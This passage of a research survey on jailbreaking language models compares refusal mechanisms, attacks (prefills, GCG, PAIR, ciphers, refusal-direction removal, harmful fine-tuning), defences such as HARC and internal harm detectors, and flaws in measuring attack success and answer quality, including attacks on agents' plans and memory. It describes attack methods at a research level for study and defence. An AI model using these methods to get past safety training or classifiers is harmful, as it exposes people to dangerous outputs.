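Kwon then blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the prefill. Refusals rose to 24%, compared with 1% when the same amount of attention was blocked elsewhere. This could mean that the prefill had been suppressing refusal. To test this, Kwon repeated the experiment on the base model, which had no safety training. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results.

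A prefill can't suppress refusal in a model that was never trained to refuse, so most of the effect must come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. Safety training mainly affected what the model did once the prefill's influence was gone. Kwon worked alone as an independent researcher and ran most of the causal tests on small models, but the base-model comparison is a strong control.

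Attacks that change the weights can also produce similar behaviour in different ways. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) jailbroke Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by training them on harmful answers, rewarding harmful answers through reinforcement learning, or removing the refusal direction. All three methods gave nearly the highest possible harmfulness scores. Restoring the original refusal direction strongly repaired the models that had lost it, partly repaired those trained by reinforcement learning, and did almost nothing for those trained on harmful answers.

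The models trained by reinforcement learning still judged harmful requests to be policy violations about as reliably as the original models did. When Kabir and Tiganj told them to reflect on safety before answering, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and to 2.7 in Llama. The models trained on harmful answers had largely lost that judgment. With reflection, their harmfulness fell only from 4.8 to 4.1 in Qwen, but from 4.9 to 2.5 in Llama, slightly below the 2.7 reached after reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj describe these models as barely responding to reflection, which fits the Qwen result but not the Llama one.

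They also didn't repeat the training with different random seeds or fully match the amount of training across methods. So the finding that the refusal direction repaired some models better than others is more convincing than the division into three separate types of failure.

### Whether the families share a mechanism

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) provided the best early evidence for a shared mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested 25 types of jailbreak prompt on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each effective type, they averaged the change in activations between plain requests and their jailbreak versions. They then subtracted this average from the model's activations as it processed successful jailbreaks of every type.

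After the change was subtracted, only 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average, depending on the model and the type of jailbreak the change came from. Subtracting a random change of the same size left 57% to 71% working. The method also transferred between GCG suffixes and readable prompts, which have little in common as text.

This shows that the same remedy can work against different jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence that they share a cause. Models normally refuse the plain requests, so subtracting the change pushes activations back towards those of a refused request. That might restore refusal however the jailbreak had weakened it. Ball and colleagues did find that effective jailbreaks usually lowered the model's recognition of harm, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak worked.

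The studies suggest that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms, which don't match the division between language tampering and architecture exploitation. Persona prompts and harmful reinforcement learning belong to different families, but under either one the model can still recognize a request as harmful while complying with it. PAIR and code disguise both change only the wording, yet they have different effects inside the model. Prefills and removal of the refusal direction both exploit the architecture, but a prefill, unlike the removal, doesn't change how the model processes the prompt.

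Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none of it shows what happens inside the largest hosted models. HARC's map of harm and refusal covers three attacks and shows which signals accompany success, but not whether they cause it. The experiments on role play, suffixes and prefills do test causes, by changing the model's computation and measuring the result, but each covers only one kind of attack.

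### What the account offers for defence

If a model still recognizes a prompt as harmful when it fails to refuse, a service could use that internal signal to detect the harm. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that it correctly classified 75% of persuasion prompts on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The detector should do worse on disguises that keep the model from recognizing the harm. A detector can also depend too much on the wording of its training examples. Kwon's detector gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful prompts from the set used in training but only 0.49 to harmful prompts from another set.

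HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, changes the model instead. Chua and colleagues fine-tune it so that harmful prompts activate both directions. If p_h and p_r are the cosine similarities of a prompt's activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is a target, the penalty on a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r)

If the target were 0.5, a persona prompt with p_h = 0.6 and p_r = 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, entirely because its refusal signal is too weak. Training then strengthens refusal on such prompts. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, where recognition of harm often returns. Training also discourages both signals on harmless prompts and keeps ordinary answers close to the original model's.

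A judge model scored the attacks before and after training:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 47.0% → 6.0% | 74.8% → 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% → 1.0% | 72.8% → 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% → 1.0% | 63.7% → 1.0% |
| Code disguise | 35.0% → 29.0% | 41.7% → 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% → 9.2% | 63.2% → 13.3% |

The average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. The reductions were very large for three attacks but only about 1.2-fold for code disguise. Chua and colleagues explain that disguised code barely activates either direction, so the training has little to strengthen. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate of code disguise fell further, from 68.8% to 24.2%.

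Ordinary refusal training on the same data also cut the average, to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, so coupling the directions can't account for all of the improvement. HARC's advantage was clearer on harmless requests. On a set of questions that only sound dangerous, it lowered Llama's refusals from 10.9% to 3.5%, while ordinary refusal training raised them to 23.9%. HARC hardly changed general ability.

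HARC's results apply to attackers who can only write prompts. Chua and colleagues left GCG out of their tests and didn't try attacks designed to defeat the method. Someone with the weights could undo HARC by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

Xie and colleagues tried to defend against some of the attacks that HARC leaves out. They trained models to refuse while randomly removing the refusal direction at different layers and tokens, sometimes after the answer had already begun harmfully. They report that this reduced attack success by about 95% across six attacks, including prefills and removal of the refusal direction, though those two closely resemble the training conditions. They explicitly excluded attackers who fine-tune the model.

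## How success, cost and answer quality compare

Three teams have run the GCG suffix search against the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, got a success rate of 48%. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, got 37% when they counted one answer per request and 79% when they counted 50 answers. Mia and colleagues got 0%.

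The teams used different harmful requests and different judges of success. In the first study, the model answered 39% of the questions without any attack, so GCG added only nine percentage points. Rankings based on published success rates therefore partly reflect differences in how the studies were set up.

### How many attempts count

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that papers call the attack success rate: the share of all attempts that succeed, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, and the share of requests for which at least one of several versions of the attack succeeds.

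These can be far apart. Suppose 1% of all attempts succeed, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts on each request. If every request has the same 1% chance, at least one attempt works on 63% of them, as in the earlier example of respelling. But the same 1% could come from a tenth of the requests succeeding 10% of the time and the rest never. Then the attacker succeeds on

0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) ≈ 10%

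Nobody can convert one kind of rate into the other without knowing how the chances vary between requests.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a well-known comparison of two attacks allowed one of them many more answers per request. In that comparison, "generation exploitation", which leaves the request alone and varies the decoding settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. But generation exploitation had 392 answers to choose from for each request, and GCG had one. With 392 answers, even a request with a 1% chance of success per answer succeeds 98% of the time.

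Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment with 49 answers at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, while many others became less likely to work. The model moved from the second case in the example above towards the first.

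Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain requests, with no jailbreak prompt. Chu and colleagues had given most attacks up to 50 tries at each request but the plain requests only one, which worked 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova's team sampled 50 answers to each plain request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's study had reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. Jailbreaks should be compared with plain requests that get the same number of tries.

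### What the judge counts

A judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some harmful answers and wrongly flags some harmless ones. If the true success rate is α, the rate a study can expect to measure is

(share of harmful answers it catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each give harmful answers 50% of the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates can still be 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second.

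Judge errors distort the measured rate of harmful answers more as models get safer. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless answers, the measured rate is about 5.9%, and most of that comes from harmless answers flagged by mistake.

Real judges treat models and attacks differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suspect that gibberish suffixes produce more rambling, invented answers, which some judges count as successes.

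Judges also differ in what they measure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes several designs. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero and rates any other answer on how convincing and specific it is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. JailMeter extracts the parts of the answer that are relevant to the request, then checks whether they are complete enough.

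A judge like JADES might split a harmless request for a cake recipe into ingredients (weight 0.5), method (0.3) and oven temperature (0.2). An answer with only a perfect list of ingredients would score 0.5. StrongREJECT might score the same answer higher for being confident and specific, and a check for stock refusal phrases would count it as a complete success. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) adds a separate category for answers in which the model misses the harmful intent and writes about something else.

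The tone of an answer can affect its score. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which judge models rated the quality of answers to 150 questions, along with sad, cheerful, angry and fearful versions of the same answers. The ratings changed with tone, by different amounts for different judges. The judges were rating general quality rather than harm, so the result is a reason to check whether tone distorts success rates, not proof that it does.

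### Which requests

Chu and colleagues' 160 questions cover 16 categories from the usage policies of five companies. Across nine models, plain questions about illegal activities succeeded 3% of the time, while those about hiding the use of AI succeeded 94% of the time.

Some of the questions aren't harmful, such as one that asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten questions on political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two wouldn't. We can learn little about a model's safety from a high success rate on such questions.

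Averaging over all 160 questions also hides how the effect of jailbreaks varies, because it combines a large gain on dangerous requests with a loss on requests that needed no jailbreak. For illegal activities, the average jailbreak raised success from 3% to 42%. In six of the milder categories it lowered success, probably because the jailbreak text itself triggered refusals in some models. For hiding AI use, success fell from 94% to 67%.

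### Attacks under common conditions

Despite its questions, *JailbreakRadar* is useful because all 17 attacks faced the same judge and the same requests. Chu and colleagues also repeated the tests with eight defences, separately and together. These are the lowest and highest averages within each family:

| How the attacker gets the prompt | No added defence | All eight defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
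| Copies a popular human-written prompt | 43–62% | 0% |
| Disguises the request | 16–63% | 2–36% |
| Searches for variations on a human-written prompt | 58–87% | 0% |
| Searches using feedback, as GCG and PAIR do | 45–65% | 2–19% |
| Trains an attacking model | 34–56% | 0–4% |
| Changes only the decoding settings | 68% | Not reported |
| Asks plainly | 42% | Not reported |

The attack with the highest average success rate without defences, 87%, fell to zero against all eight defences. It started from a human-written template, and prompts built that way are similar enough for a small filter called Prompt Guard to recognise them. PAIR and TAP, which write more varied prompts, still succeeded on 16% and 19% of requests against the same defences. An attack's rank without defences was therefore a poor predictor of its rank with them.

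The defences behind the zeros may also have refused many harmless requests. *JailbreakRadar* measured how many jailbreaks got past the defences, but neither of its measures counts harmless requests refused. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, Prompt Guard stopped all nine attacks but also blocked every harmless question. It must have been set up differently in *JailbreakRadar*, where it let most PAIR prompts through, but the result shows why a defence's success rate should be reported with its false-alarm rate.

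The average success rates don't all cover the same models. GCG needs access to a model's weights, so Chu and colleagues ran it on only five open models, while PAIR's average covers all nine. On the five models tested with both attacks, GCG succeeded more often than PAIR, by 57% to 53%. PAIR's overall average is higher, at 64%, because it includes the other four models.

The study leaves out many-shot prompts, gradual escalation, prefills and changes to the target model's weights. In its attacks "based on fine-tuning", the attacker trains a separate model to write prompts, without changing the target.

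Luo and Han gave every attack within a family the same number of queries per request, and gave plain requests that number too. They tested 19 attacks on six models with 100 harmful requests:

| Family | Queries per request | Plain request | Attacks, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personas | 5 | 22.7% | 23.3–38.5% |
| Rules about the style of the answer | 5 | 22.7% | 27.2–49.5% |
| Text optimised on other models | 15 | 30.0% | 31.0–59.2% |
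| Disguises, including code and translation | 36 | 34.3% | 59.0–92.5% |
| Prompts written by another model | 80 | 36.8% | 45.5–76.2% |

The plain-request column shows the effect of persistence alone. The budgets differ, so each family is best compared with the plain requests in its own row. Disguises gained the most over plain requests, 25 to 58 points, while personas gained 1 to 16. Half the targets were old models such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which raises all the averages. On the two newest targets, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, personas did worse than plain requests. Luo and Han tested only single messages from a user without access to the model's internals, so escalation and altered models are missing here too.

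In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) covered more attacks by having AI agents turn published papers into working code. They reproduced 30 attacks, first under each paper's original conditions, where their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average and by as much as 20. They then ran the attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge throughout. For five attacks, they also compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from both the paper and its original code. Adding the code raised average success from 66.5% to 86.3%, so details that a paper leaves out can matter as much as the choice of attack.

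In the common test, attacks that put the request into a structured format, such as code or a specification, had an average success rate of 66%. Stories and roles averaged 60%, and simple rewording 39%. These averages are weak predictors of how well an attack will work on any one model. On GPT-5.1, released in 2025, the success rates of individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the average attack succeeded only 9% of the time, but one succeeded 82% of the time. A developer who tested that model with a handful of attacks could easily have missed that one.

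Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its own default settings, so the number of attempts varied between attacks. They left out every attack that needs white-box access.

### Searching for a prompt or asking again

An attacker with limited computing power can spend it on improving a prompt or on sampling more answers to the prompt they have. Beyer and colleagues measured this trade-off for five automated search methods on four open models, using 100 requests. If one step of the search costs as much as c sampled answers, then T steps followed by n answers cost

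T × c + n

For GCG, c was 92, so a search of 250 steps takes as much compute as generating 23,000 answers. Sampling 50 answers at the end instead of one adds only about 0.2% to that total, but it raised GCG's success from 20% to 87% on Gemma 3 1B and from 37% to 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma therefore looks safer than Llama if a study samples one answer, but less safe if it samples 50.

Across all the methods, adding samples raised success by up to 37 points with the same amount of compute, or reduced the compute needed for the same result by up to a factor of 100. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as the search continued. Some of the success credited to clever searching in other papers may just come from trying many times.

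Searching still raises the compliance rate. GCG with 50 answers got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with 79% of requests, compared with 65% for sampling 1,000 answers to each plain request. But sampling alone used less than a twentieth of the compute. GCG worked mainly by making refusals rarer. Once the model had stopped refusing, its answers were about as harmful late in the search as early on.

Repeated queries also create problems for an attacker beyond the cost of computing. On a hosted service, each extra query gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. An attacker with 50 answers then has to work out which one is right, and the people who most need a model's help are the least able to do that. Beyer and colleagues used a judge model to pick the most harmful answer. They did not test handwritten prompts, ciphers, altered models, or any target with 10 billion parameters or more.

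### How good the answers are

It is hard to grade weapon instructions without expert knowledge, and researchers usually have no unrestricted copy of the model to compare against. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers against the correct ones. They defined the tax as

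(normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, it lost up to about 92% of that accuracy, leaving it able to solve roughly 8% of the problems. Many-shot prompts, fine-tuning and an added instruction cancelling the ban largely preserved accuracy. On the hardest competition problems, the model lost over 80% of its accuracy under PAIR and over 40% under both TAP and translation.

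A likely reason for PAIR's poor results is that the attacking model rewrites the request, and changing one detail of a mathematics problem can change its answer. Nikolić and colleagues also tried telling the attacking model to change only the text around the problem. Rewriting may damage an open-ended request less than an exact one, so 92% is probably too high for many real requests.

A further test relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training. Researchers reworded mathematics problems to sound sinister, so that the model refused most of them. They then compared its answers to these problems with its answers to versions about unicorns and potions. PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

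Success and answer quality had no clear relationship. Many-shot prompts preserved quality but got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one set-up. The model normally answered 79% of those questions correctly, so the attack would yield correct answers to at most about 16% of them. An attack that succeeds more often but greatly reduces accuracy could yield more or fewer correct answers than that, so success rates alone aren't enough to compare attacks.

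Disguises can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without them, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

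Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Role play and similar attacks reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model stronger than Haiku. The complex ciphers reduced it more, and their effect shrank more gradually as the models improved.

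Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The results probably differ because the attacks did. Most of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks were ciphers, from which a better model can recover the whole question, whereas PAIR's attacker can remove details that no model can restore. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

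The remaining loss was greater on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on the difficult science questions and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling biology facts. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to do more damage (rank correlation 0.69). In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%, so multiple-choice tests may understate the loss on long projects.

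Developers can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less accurate. Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box search for text that gets a request past a classifier. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. The added text targets the classifier and leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the added text.

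Changing the model itself also tends to preserve its abilities. The fine-tuning in *The Jailbreak Tax* is weak evidence for this, because it removed an artificial ban and trained the model on correct answers about the banned subject, which helped prepare it for the test. But erasing the refusal direction also left most test scores almost unchanged, and silencing experts lowered scores by a few points on average, though some losses were much larger. The attackers who can preserve the most ability are mostly those with access to the model's weights.

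### When the model can act

An agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as a search engine or an email account, sometimes keeping notes in memory. Its final answer is only one of its outputs, so a judge that reads only that answer can miss a successful attack. If the model in the guessing game could send email, for example, it might email the player the word "marzipan" and then reply that it can't reveal the secret, and the judge would record a refusal.

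Mia and colleagues measured the intermediate steps of an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. One attack, TRACE, works on the agent's planning by breaking a harmful task into smaller ones:

| Condition | Harmful final answers | Unsafe plans | Unsafe use of tools | Seconds per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | 13.5% | 26.0% | 75.0% | 32 |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% | 68.4% | 122 |
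| TRACE, with self-evaluation as a defence | 0% | 93.6% | 78.6% | 503 |

TRACE more than tripled the share of unsafe plans compared with plain requests. It produced slightly fewer harmful answers, which are the usual measure of success, but the percentages fit a set of 52 requests, in which case the difference is a single request. The defence removed every harmful final answer but left the planning unchanged, and it made each task take four times as long.

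An attack on the agent's memory gave a similar result. With the same defence, harmful final answers fell from 17.3% to 0%, but 95.7% of the memory entries were still unsafe. The agent could retrieve those entries in a later task.

An unsafe plan does no damage until the agent acts on it, and TRACE didn't clearly increase unsafe tool use, which was already common with plain requests. The table shows that checking the final answer didn't make the earlier steps safe. To prevent harm, a provider would have to check each action before the agent takes it. The models tested were small and had weak safeguards, so these rates probably don't apply to the strongest agents.

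### How much work an attack takes

Against a well-defended service, the time an expert needs may be more informative than a success rate. As mentioned earlier, the figures for a complete jailbreak were 27 hours with Anthropic's separate filters and 100 hours with its joint filters. For the system with two classifiers in sequence, Cunningham and colleagues report an average of 33 hours per high-risk failure, which is a looser standard than a complete jailbreak.

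These averages include only people who succeeded. If 100 people each work for 17 hours and one of them finds a jailbreak, the average time to success is 17 hours, but the search took 1,700 hours in total. An organisation should expect to need something closer to the total, because 17 hours is the time taken by one lucky or skilled person. Once a strategy is found, reusing it takes almost no work until the provider blocks it.

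Automated attacks need fewer queries when they work. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which TAP reached 94% success on GPT-4o with 30 queries. Such figures go out of date quickly, and TAP never worked on GPT-5.1 in Fang and colleagues' tests.

Wu and colleagues also point out that deeper access gives an attacker more lasting control. Retraining changes every later answer, while a suffix affects only one. An attacker with many requests may therefore do less work overall by retraining the model once than by making a smaller effort for each request.

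### The families side by side

The table below omits success rates because no study has tested all these families with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. Many entries are based on models that developers have since replaced.

| Family | Access needed | Effort | Answer quality | Transfer to other models | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respelling | Black-box | Little skill, but up to thousands of attempts | Little evidence | The method works widely, but single variants are unreliable | Normalising the text that a filter reads |
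| Ciphers and code | Black-box | One prompt, once someone has devised the disguise | Large losses on weaker models, smaller on stronger ones | Only to models that can decode the text | Checking question and answer together |
| Other languages and verse | Black-box | A translation or a rewrite | Translation cost over 40% on hard mathematics; little evidence for verse | Varies greatly between developers | Safety training on more kinds of text |
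| Personas and persuasion | Black-box | Minutes for a copied prompt | Small losses on stronger models | Famous prompts rarely work on newer models | Training models to reason about policy |
| Rewriting by a second model | Black-box | Tens of queries and an attacking model | Losses of up to 92% on exact problems | Better when the attacker adapts to each target | Training on policy, and checks on the answer |
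| Optimised suffixes | Weights of the target or a similar model | Heavy computing for each search | Almost no loss in tests on Claude models | Poor, except to close relatives | Perplexity filters and output classifiers |
| Many-shot prompts | Black-box, with a long context window | Hundreds of examples | Little loss | Uneven | Warnings around the prompt, and classifiers |
| Prefill | Control of the answer's opening | A line or so, sometimes tailored to the model | Judges found the answers helpful, but nobody checked their accuracy | Wide among open models | Withdrawing prefill, and output classifiers |
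| Changed weights or activations | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | One skilled job, after which others can copy the model | Usually small losses | The attacker repeats the job for each model | Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training |
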